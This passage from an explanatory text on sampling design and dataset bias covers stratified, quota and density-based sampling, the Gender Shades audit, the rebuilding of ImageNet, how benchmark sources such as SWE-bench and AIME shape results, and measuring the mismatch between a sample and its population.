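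Even for the overall average, a proportional split is not quite the best one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the alternatives from a single problem, choosing the group sizes n_g, with a fixed total, to minimise Σ a_g / n_g. The solution makes each n_g proportional to √a_g. Setting a_g = π_g², where π_g is the group's share of the population, assumes nothing about how well the model does on each group and gives the proportional sample. Setting a_g = π_g² S_g², where S_g is the standard deviation of the results within the group, minimises the variance of the weighted average. This gives n_g ∝ π_g S_g, known as *Neyman allocation*, which takes more items from groups whose results vary more.

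For the bank, S is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for A and √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for B. Neyman allocation takes 66 sentences from B instead of 50, which shrinks the overall margin by about 0.005 points. The gain is larger when a model is almost always right on one group and right half the time on another, but the team needs to know this before the test. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) calls Neyman allocation impractical and uses it only as an ideal for comparison. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) used a second model's predictions to estimate the variation when testing CLIP, which matches images with text. Neyman allocation helped a great deal on some tasks but did worse than the baseline on others. Proportional allocation never gained as much but was safer. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates its estimates of the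 variation as the labels come in.

### Four ways to draw the sample

In *simple random sampling*, the bank numbers every sentence in its archive, has a computer pick 1,000 different numbers at random, and takes the sentences with those numbers. The bank doesn't need to know anything about the callers. The number of sentences from group B depends on chance, and will be between about 37 and 63 in 19 draws out of 20.

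*Stratified sampling*, the method Neyman recommended, removes that element of chance. The bank sorts the archive into A and B, draws a set number of sentences at random from each, and records the weights (each group's size divided by the number drawn from it). This procedure can produce either the proportional sample or the equal split. With proportional numbers, it narrows the overall margin only from 1.900 to 1.895 points here, because the model's accuracy differs so little between the groups. The main benefit is control over how many sentences come from B. However, the bank must know which sentences belong to B before it draws. If the archive doesn't record this, someone has to listen to a larger random batch first and sort it.

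*Quota sampling* also fixes the numbers in advance, but lets whoever collects the data choose the units. A recruiter who needs 500 sentences from group B takes the first willing callers and stops at 500. The group shares match the plan, but nobody knows the inclusion probabilities, and the willing callers may speak more clearly than the rest. Kiær's enumerators worked similarly when they visited rich and poor households but missed the young bachelors.

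A dataset planned around quotas can still end up unbalanced. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of 10,318 face and body photographs of 1,981 people that Sony AI collected to test vision models for bias. The plan, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), was to have roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony gave the data vendors who recruited participants diversity targets for the collection as a whole, but younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry ended up overrepresented, and older people underrepresented. Participants also had to pass a short English test, which probably makes some of them unlike other people where they live.

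The dataset still served part of the purpose of a coverage sample, because Xiang and colleagues used it to find that models did worse on older people, which nobody had documented before. Finer comparisons are harder because splitting the photographs by age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, and one extra mistake in a group of nine moves the score by 11 percentage points.

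*Density-based sampling* favours unusual units without requiring anyone to name the groups. Kjærsgaard, Grønberg and Clemmensen (2021), in *Sampling To Improve Predictions For Underrepresented Observations In Imbalanced Data*, describe each unit by a list of numbers and calculate its average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours. They then sample at random, with each unit's probability equal to its average distance divided by the total for all units. A unit with an average distance of 6 is three times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with an average distance of 2. Because the probabilities are known, an analyst can weight the sample back to the data it came from. The outcome depends on how the team measures distance. For example, recording age in months instead of years makes differences in age count twelve times as much unless the team rescales age.

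They tested the method on simulated records from a penicillin factory, in which 90 batches ran under normal control and 10 had faults. Linear models trained on a density-based sample, a tenth the size of the available training data, had about 3% more error on the whole test set than models trained on all the data, but less error on the tenth of the test records in the sparsest regions. They used the same distance measure to choose the sample and to identify the sparse test records, which favours the method. But most of the sparse records came from the faulty batches, which a factory would most like to understand.

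### Coverage in training data

The bank can reweight a test score after the test, but the mix of groups in a training set affects the model itself. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore treats the group shares as a design choice, like the loss function.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two designs on US census data. They used data on 195,665 working people in California and fitted linear regressions to predict the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, working hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a different fifth of the people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest. They stratified the proportional sample by age, sex and race, which gave 54 strata, and used density-based sampling to draw the coverage sample.

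Training on the proportional sample gave a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost as low as the 0.7912 from the full training data, which was five times larger. The density-based sample gave an error about 5% higher, at 0.8321. The proportional sample also closely matched the population on working hours, even though it was not stratified on that variable.

They also compared the predicted incomes of White people, who were 62% of the California data, with those of Native Americans, who were 0.9%. The disparity, measured as the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two groups' predicted incomes, was 0.2401 for the model trained on the proportional sample and 0.1637 for the one trained on the density-based sample. This disparity doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that predicted the same income for everyone would score zero and be useless. A second measure, which takes people's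 actual incomes into account, was also lower with the density-based sample, at 0.0010 compared with 0.0017. The second measure is better evidence of more even treatment, but neither one gives the model's error on Native Americans.

The coverage sample did best outside California. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California-trained models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the density-based coverage sample had the lower error in 41 of the 50 places, and its error was about 4% lower on average. When the models predicted only whether someone earned more than $50,000, coverage did better in 43 places. When they trained on Massachusetts instead, coverage again helped on average but did worse in states that resembled Massachusetts.

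These results apply to training data and very simple models. If income were a linear function of these features, both samples would produce about the same model. The models differ because the linear fit is poor for some feature values, and the sample affects which ones. With a more flexible model, training on the coverage sample might reduce accuracy less on the home population and improve it less elsewhere.

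*Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with more flexible models, built from many decision trees. The models predict a hillside's factor of safety, which is below 1 if the slope is unstable. Each training example requires a run of physics software, and the test compared two ways of choosing 600 runs. The first spread them evenly over inputs such as the angle of the slope. The second used its last 300 runs to even out the outputs, because unstable slopes were rare. The second method made the models more accurate than the first between 0.5 and 1 and less accurate between 1 and 2. Both ranges matter for engineering decisions, and there was no demonstrated gain over the two together.

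The ordinary design already had 35–37% of its relevant examples between 1 and 2, and the target in the balanced design was 27.9%, so balancing removed examples from a region where engineers needed them. Balancing outputs is different from covering inputs, but with a fixed budget, both add examples in one region by taking them from another, and a rare region may not be important enough to justify that.

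Density-based sampling picks up a small group, however important, only if the features set that group apart. In the census data, race was one of the features, so Native Americans tended to lie in sparse regions. Without that feature, the method would have been no more likely to select a Native American with a typical age, education and working week than anyone else with similar values. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an earlier study in which choosing a varied set of images did not reliably improve the balance of men and women, because images of men and women were too similar in the features used.

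Adding more data from a group does not always improve the model's performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that balancing groups in the training data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others, depending on how clearly the model's internal representation separates the groups.

### Gender Shades

One of the best-known coverage samples in machine learning consists of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) created it for *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female.

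The existing face benchmarks were poorly suited to such a test. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. A face recognition system's accuracy on it had been reported as 97.35%, with no breakdown by group. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin types in two other benchmarks and found that 86.2% of the people in Adience and 79.6% of those in IJB-A had lighter skin, even though the US government had designed IJB-A to be geographically diverse. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 22 were women with darker skin.

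For a better balance, Buolamwini and Gebru looked for parliaments with a high share of women in countries where most people have either very dark or very light skin. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and used official portraits from the parliaments' websites. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then divided into lighter and darker halves. Each of the four combinations of gender and skin type made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

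"Gender Shades" reports how products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ performed on the portraits in the spring of 2017. The table gives their error rates in per cent. The last column averages each product's error rates for the four groups, weighted by each group's share of IJB-A.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All portraits | With IJB-A's mix |
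|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

On a test set with IJB-A's mix of skin types and genders, Microsoft's product would have scored almost 98% while misclassifying one in five darker-skinned women. Breaking the results down by group would have helped only a little, because IJB-A has just 22 darker-skinned women, too few for a good estimate, compared with about 270 in the parliamentary set.

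The set is meant for comparing groups. Its figures for all portraits do not estimate anything about the products' users, since no product serves a population made up of six parliaments. Even comparisons between groups need care, because the African and European portraits differed in quality. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and included both skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker-skinned women.

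The cause of these errors is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a later study in which Muthukumar found that skin type by itself had very little effect on an open-source classifier. A coverage sample can show which group a model fails on, but the trait that defines the group may not be the reason for the failures.

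In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate on darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5, and IBM's from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. The companies did not have the portraits, so they could not have trained on them, but the published description was detailed enough for them to build a similar set.

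Results improved on this task, but differences between groups remained on others. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *CIFA* (2026) reports that differences between groups are still a concern in current general-purpose models, and that a demographically balanced test can miss failures that occur only when a group appears in a particular visual setting. The parliamentary portraits could not have revealed such failures because their poses were fixed and their lighting was even.

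### Matching the design to the claim

The choice of design follows from the sentence that the dataset is meant to support.

- If the sentence gives an average over the population, such as "the model gets __% of our callers' sentences right", use a proportional sample. Neyman allocation is worth the trouble only if the team already has good estimates of how much the results vary within each group.
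- If it gives a figure for one group or compares groups, start from the margin that the claim can tolerate. For a margin of 5 points at an accuracy of about 80%, the team needs 246 items from each group, however small the group's share of the population.
- If the team wants to make both kinds of claim, it should stratify, take extra items from the small groups, and publish the weights along with the data.
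- If the sentence is about a place or period whose mix of groups is still unknown, the sample should cover the attributes most likely to differ there. Publishing the result for each group then lets readers apply the new mix when they know it.

The same questions apply to training data, but the answer is less certain because it depends on the model. A team that has the resources should train a model on each kind of sample and compare the results on a test set with enough items from every group it cares about.

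These rules assume that the team can draw at random from a sampling frame. With a quota sample, even a precise figure for a group describes only the kind of people the recruiters found, and weighting the data afterwards corrects only for measured differences. Failures that occur once in 100,000 items need other methods, because a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. If the budget cannot cover every group in the claim, the team can merge some groups or leave some out of the claim.

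## How collection choices bias a dataset

Few datasets are random samples from a complete list of the target population. Most come from a convenient source and then go through several rounds of selection, each of which can change the dataset's composition. An uneven dataset may also reflect an equally uneven population, so it helps to check the population before blaming the collection process.

### Real skew and extrinsic bias

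In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, were women. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use this figure as an example of a skew in the world itself. A random sample of photographs of these executives would show about 5% women, and a larger or more careful sample would too. Whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that share is a separate decision, and Google has changed its results to show more women.

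Suresh and Guttag also mention datasets collected through smartphone apps. Older and poorer people are less likely to own a smartphone, so these datasets underrepresent them. This is an *extrinsic bias*, a distortion that comes from how the data were collected rather than from the population itself (papers on language processing also use the term for harm that appears in a downstream task).

A group can be scarce in a dataset both because of how the data was collected and because the group is a small part of the population. Suppose women make up 5% of executives but only 2% of the people in a collection of executives' photographs. Better sampling can raise their share to 5%. To go higher, the team has to choose a coverage sample, which deliberately includes more of a small group than its share of the population.

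### Choosing the frame

The sampling frame is often whatever data the researchers could get access to. In medicine this tends to mean the records of a few large hospitals. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined articles from 2015 to 2019 in six specialties, including radiology, dermatology and cardiology. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, 71% of the US studies with identifiable patient locations used data from California, Massachusetts or New York. About 60% used data only from those three states, and 34 states supplied no patients.

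About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. The percentages are shares of only 56 studies, so we can't use them to work out what share of the patients came from each state. But a table of units by place of origin is easy to make, and a row of zeros is a clear sign of a narrow sampling frame. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which reports a test of software that looks for bleeding in the brain, used a wider frame, with scans from 204 cities in 44 states.

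A narrow sampling frame matters if the model works less well outside it. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI that was already approved or in use. High-income and upper-middle-income countries accounted for 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries for none. Models averaged 82.9% accuracy in the country or city where they were developed, compared with 77.3% for clinicians on the same cases. Elsewhere, models averaged 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians' accuracy was only one percentage point lower in the new places, which suggests that the cases there were not much harder. But the two sets of studies also covered different diseases and models, so geography may not explain the whole drop in the models' accuracy.

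SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, draws its tasks from a dozen popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request with the code change that resolved it. This choice of projects excludes requests about a company's private code or a program in Java. Counting the tasks by project also shows how much the score depends on a few projects, since the web framework Django alone supplies more than a third of the tasks.

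### Who uploads and who volunteers

Even within the sampling frame, people often decide what to contribute. YFCC100M contains about 100 million photographs and videos that users uploaded to the photo site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier labelled about 44 million of them "Outdoor", the most common label, and about 11 million "People". Users presumably photograph a mountain more readily than the office where they work.

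Whether the abundance of mountains is extrinsic bias depends on the target population. It reflects the photos that a model for sorting Flickr uploads would process, but it misrepresents the scenes a household robot would encounter. Counting the rooms, streets and landscapes in an ordinary day would reveal this mismatch.

Contributors are also concentrated in some countries. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) worked out the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, a public, freely licensed collection. More than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. The same paper reported the 45% US share in ImageNet mentioned earlier. The pictures they could locate may not be typical of the rest, but the location data would have to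 be very wrong for China and India, the two most populous countries, to have a share proportional to their populations.

Shankar and colleagues then asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures online from communities they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. In every case the researchers examined, the face influenced the model more than the clothes or any other part of the picture did. The participants had trouble finding local pictures for some categories, such as a baseball infielder, so the categories as well as the photographs had an American bias. They also found their pictures through web search, which relies on image classifiers, so the pictures that classifiers handle worst were probably missing and the true difference may be larger.

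Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models using prompts and votes from volunteers. A visitor to the website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The visitors are people willing to compare chatbots, they ask about whatever interests them, and some vote more often than others. The ranking therefore estimates these visitors' preferences on their own prompts. A hospital choosing a model for its nurses would need to know how closely the nurses' questions and preferences resemble the visitors', and could start by comparing a sample of prompts from each group.

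### Search-engine ranking

Many image datasets began with a list of words typed into a search engine. A collector who takes the top-ranked results gets pictures that are easy to match to the word. A search for "car" is more likely to return a whole car in good light than one partly hidden behind a hedge.

Researchers built Caltech-101, an early collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object, by running Google searches and cleaning the results by hand. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, noticed that its cars mostly appear from the side. They trained a simple program on one dataset at a time to find pictures containing a car, then tested each trained version on six datasets. They measured average precision, which is 100 if the program ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The program trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on new pictures from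 Caltech-101 and an average of 26.7 on the other five datasets.

When a model scores almost perfectly on test pictures from its own dataset but poorly on other datasets, it usually means that the pictures in its dataset are too much alike. The scores alone don't show how much of that similarity came from Google's ranking and how much from the hand-cleaning. Separating the two effects would require keeping the search results that the cleaners threw away, along with each picture's position in the ranking.

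### Annotator agreement and the rebuilding of ImageNet

ImageNet's creators also started from search results. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed a given category, such as goldfish or throne. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. The creators kept only images that a clear majority had picked, so the benchmark lacks many pictures that people find confusing, which a model used on ordinary photographs will also have to classify.

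Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed how much this filter matters in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they built a second ImageNet test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using new Flickr pictures from about the same years, similar searches and the same instructions to workers. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one category, and at least ten workers judged each picture. The grids included some images from the original test set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new images together. For each of the 1,000 categories, they chose ten new images with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

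All the models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The accuracy of the model that did best on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new test because its images were slightly harder. The models might instead have overfit to the old test images, which researchers had been adjusting them to for almost ten years, but then the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. In fact, each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one, and the models kept nearly the same order. To see how much the workers' agreement mattered, Recht's team built two more test sets from the same pool of pictures, with stricter rules.

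| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand and removed the wrong ones. Even so, the choice of rule changed the average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks they tested. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the set in the top row should have been the closest match, but accuracy fell most on that set.

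In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the accuracy drop between ImageNet and its replication, ImageNet-v2, to the small number of workers who judged each image. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it, and the error does not cancel out when the images come from different pools.

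Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Ninety per cent of all workers would pick a clear image, and 60% would pick an unclear one. The original test set has already gone through a filter, so 800 of every 1,000 images are clear. In the unfiltered pool from Flickr, only 200 of every 1,000 are. Ten workers judge each image, and the team replaces old images that got exactly eight votes with new images that got exactly eight votes. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting eight votes, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance. On average, this gives:

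| Source of 1,000 images | Clear, with 8 votes | Unclear, with 8 votes | True selection frequency of these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| Flickr pool | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Although the old and new images each got eight votes out of ten, most of the old ones are clear images that happened to get slightly fewer votes than expected, and most of the new ones are unclear images that happened to get more. A model that finds unclear images harder will therefore score lower on the new ones. If 100 workers judged each image, the clear ones would get about 90 votes and the unclear ones about 60, so the team would rarely confuse them.

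Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a smoother version, in which true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a common family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the curve is Beta(α, β) for Flickr and Beta(α + 1, β) for the original test set, and n workers judge each image, then the rebuilt set is a mixture of the two:

n / (n + α + β) × original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr

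With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the rebuilt set follows the original curve and the other 29% follows the Flickr curve. Using forty workers would reduce the Flickr part to 9%, but no finite number of workers would remove it entirely.

Rechecking the ten votes could not have revealed this error, because the team had chosen the images to make those votes agree. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The rebuilt set's average selection frequency had been two points above the old set's in the original measurement, but in the new one it was 80.7%, compared with 85.2% for the old set. Both averages rose, probably because the new study screened its workers more strictly, but the same workers had judged both sets. The researchers also repeated the matching on the older votes, using five workers per image instead of ten. The gap in accuracy grew from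 12 points to 14, as it should if the explanation is correct.

They then estimated how the models would have done if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker votes cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even in 40 votes cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Other differences between the images or a little overfitting could explain the rest.

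Neither test set measures accuracy on all Flickr pictures of the 1,000 categories, because both leave out the images that workers disagreed about most. If accuracy rises steeply with selection frequency, excluding these images has probably inflated the score. The size of the inflation can be estimated if a dataset's creators publish the votes and keep the rejected images.

### Keeping what models get wrong

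Some benchmark creators remove items that are easy for current models. One method, AFLite, repeatedly trains a simple model and deletes the examples it predicts most easily. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) describes AFLite as a way to remove items that a model can solve through accidental patterns, such as a word that appears mostly in correct answers. AFLite can do that, but it can also remove items that are easy without such patterns, which are common in the target population.

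The filter also biases comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and 400 of their errors are on the same questions. If a team keeps only the 1,000 questions that A got wrong, A necessarily scores 0% on them and B scores 60%, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set. If A's answers vary between attempts, its score will also rise when the team runs it again, because some of its errors were due to chance. This is the same effect as with the workers' votes.

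If the model used for filtering scores much lower than other models of similar quality, that is a sign of this bias. Testing all the models on a random sample of the unfiltered items as well can correct for it. The filtered set is still useful for finding weaknesses, as long as nobody reports a score on it as an error rate for the population.

### What is easy to score and what already exists

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, is the largest body of evidence on where test items for language models come from. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. A language model narrowed these down to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 and answered a set of questions about each. The review's own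 sampling frame excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Two experts who read the same article agreed only moderately, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the creators used only convenience sampling. The review also gives the 27.0% mentioned earlier as the share that combined convenience sampling with other methods. The total that used it may therefore be higher, at 39.3%. Random sampling was used in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%.

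Convenience affects the kind of task as well as its source. A computer can instantly check whether an answer exactly matches a stored one. 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. Multiple-choice questions, which appeared in 40.0%, are also easy to score, but people rarely ask a chatbot to choose from four options. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

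SWE-bench's selection rule favours tasks that can be checked automatically. A task was included only if the original code change came with tests that failed before the change and passed afterwards. This makes scoring reliable, but it excludes requests such as "make this function easier to read", for which there is usually no test. Agent benchmarks in general concentrate on software, where automatic checks are plentiful. One can detect this bias by listing the requests that users make and marking those whose answers the benchmark cannot score.

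Reusing old material saves even more work than automatic scoring. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% took items from human exams and other existing sources. An exam's authors chose its questions for their own purposes, and whoever reuses them inherits those choices. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that has become a popular test of language models, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. An engineer's problem might have the same structure but contain a load of 7,318.6 newtons, and the engineer cannot tell from an AIME score how well a model handles such numbers. One sign of inherited choices is a regularity that has no reason to exist in the population, such as answers that are always small whole numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend comparing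 results on the old and new versions whenever someone adapts a benchmark.

Synthetic data can keep the biases of the data its generator was trained on. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a separate image generator on each of three datasets. Another model correctly matched 77.6% of the generated images to the dataset behind them, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks, 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size.

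### The age of the data

A finished dataset stays fixed while the population it was drawn from changes. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures, date from the late 2000s, and Recht and colleagues point out that cars and mobile phones have changed a good deal since. They therefore restricted their new ImageNet pictures to uploads from the original period. Otherwise, they could not have told whether a fall in accuracy came from the workers' votes or from newer objects in the pictures, such as smartphones.

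The answers to old public test items may also be in the data that developers use to train new models. A benchmark built from these items may then consist largely of questions that were in the model's training data, although most questions in the target population were not. Models tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind written by researchers, and Bean and colleagues consider exposure to the original problems the likely reason.

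Recording each item's date makes both problems easier to detect. If accuracy declines steadily for more recent items, the overall score probably overstates how well the model does today. The decline alone is not enough to determine whether the world changed or the model had already seen the old answers.

### Name That Dataset

The effects of different collection choices mix in the finished dataset, and its creators may not have recorded the steps. Torralba and Efros proposed a simple test for whether these choices have a detectable effect. They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known image datasets and trained a program to guess which dataset a picture came from. The program was right 39% of the time. If all 12 datasets were random samples of the same visual world, it could have done no better than chance, about 8%.

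The program could tell the datasets apart partly because some were meant to show whole scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped images of cars from five of the datasets, the program still correctly identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. ImageNet had many racing cars, for instance, and in LabelMe small objects often stood in front of the car.

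The datasets also differed in their pictures without cars. A program that learns to detect cars needs such pictures as examples of the rest of the world. Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors on pictures without the target object from all six datasets in their comparison, rather than only from the detector's own dataset. Performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets, apparently because the detectors misidentified some of the unfamiliar pictures as the target object.

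Over the next decade, researchers built far larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of them: YFCC100M, CC (captioned web pictures) and DataComp, which draws on the public web archive Common Crawl. A modern neural network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He repeated the test with three random sets drawn from YFCC100M alone. The network did no better than chance on new pictures from those sets, so the method itself did not produce the high score.

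Researchers disagree about how the network distinguished the datasets. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy remained between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that technical traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this conclusion. The original pictures differ in size from one dataset to another, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint marks. They showed trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they shrank all the pictures and then enlarged them again, which blurs the marks, accuracy dropped from about 85% to about 70%.

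Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to compare the content alone. They converted each picture into numbers that mostly describe what it shows, then used a program to sort the pictures into three groups without dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets in only 47% of cases. This doesn't justify their conclusion that the datasets barely differ in content, because the program finds the most natural groups, which might be people, landscapes and products. Two datasets could contain very different shares of landscapes without forming separate groups. A simple classifier trained on the same numbers identified the correct dataset 66.9% of the time.

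Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence that the datasets differ in content. They had a model write a one-sentence caption for each picture and trained a classifier on the captions alone. The classifier named the right dataset 63.8% of the time, even though captions carry no marks from resizing. YFCC100M had more outdoor scenes and people doing things in them, and DataComp had more digital graphics. Still, the 84.7% accuracy on the images themselves exaggerates the difference in content.

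A high score in this test means that the datasets cannot all be random samples of one population. It does not show which dataset is closest to the target population, or whether the differences matter for a given use. Torralba and Efros noted that comparing a dataset with the visual world requires a sample of the visual world, which could also be biased. A low score does not prove quality either, because datasets with the same bias are hard to tell apart. Of the 20 combinations of three datasets that Liu and He tried, the hardest to tell apart included DataComp and LAION, which both take their images from Common Crawl.

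Text datasets drawn from the same source can still differ because of how they were filtered. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three datasets for training language models. All three come from Common Crawl, and their creators removed duplicates and poor-quality pages in similar ways. A classifier still identified which dataset a passage came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Formatting explained only part of this result. When the classifier had to distinguish just C4 from FineWeb, removing line breaks, lists and similar features lowered its accuracy from 87% to 72%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

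These small differences affect models trained on the text. Mansour and Heckel measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a passage better. On new text from RefinedWeb, a small model trained only on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35.1, and one trained on C4 had 46.1. A model trained on the same total amount of text, taken equally from seven web collections, had a perplexity of 37.4, close to that of the model trained only on RefinedWeb.

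## Checking a sample against its population

A team needs information about the target population to judge how closely a dataset matches it. The team can compare group shares in the dataset with published population totals, or measure the distance between the dataset and a second sample that it trusts. If it has neither, it can only look for gaps inside the dataset and measure how varied the items are, which is much weaker evidence of representativeness.

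### Comparing shares

Suppose an insurer wants to test a program that summarises letters from customers. According to its records, half of the letters are in English and half are longer than a page. The team collects 200 long letters in English and 200 short ones in other languages.

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Other languages | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

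The sample's totals for language and length match the records exactly, but two of the four combinations of language and length are empty. Suppose the insurer's mail is spread evenly over all four, and the program summarises 90% of letters well in every combination except long letters in other languages, where the figure is 50%. It will score 90% on the test set and 80% on the real mail. Reweighting cannot close this gap, because the test set contains no long letters in other languages.

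One way to put a number on the mismatch is the *total variation distance*,

TV = ½ Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

where sᵢ is the share of group i in the sample and pᵢ its share in the population. It equals the fraction of the sample that the team would have to swap for items from other groups to match the population. For language alone and for length alone it is 0. For the four combinations it is 0.5, so half of the letters would have to go.

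Published totals often cover only one attribute at a time, so they limit the joint shares but don't determine them. If a share a of the population has one attribute and a share b has another, the share with both lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Long English letters could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 50% of the mail, and at 50% the team's sample would match the mail's joint shares exactly. Finding the actual share requires cross-tabulating the records or going through a random batch of letters.

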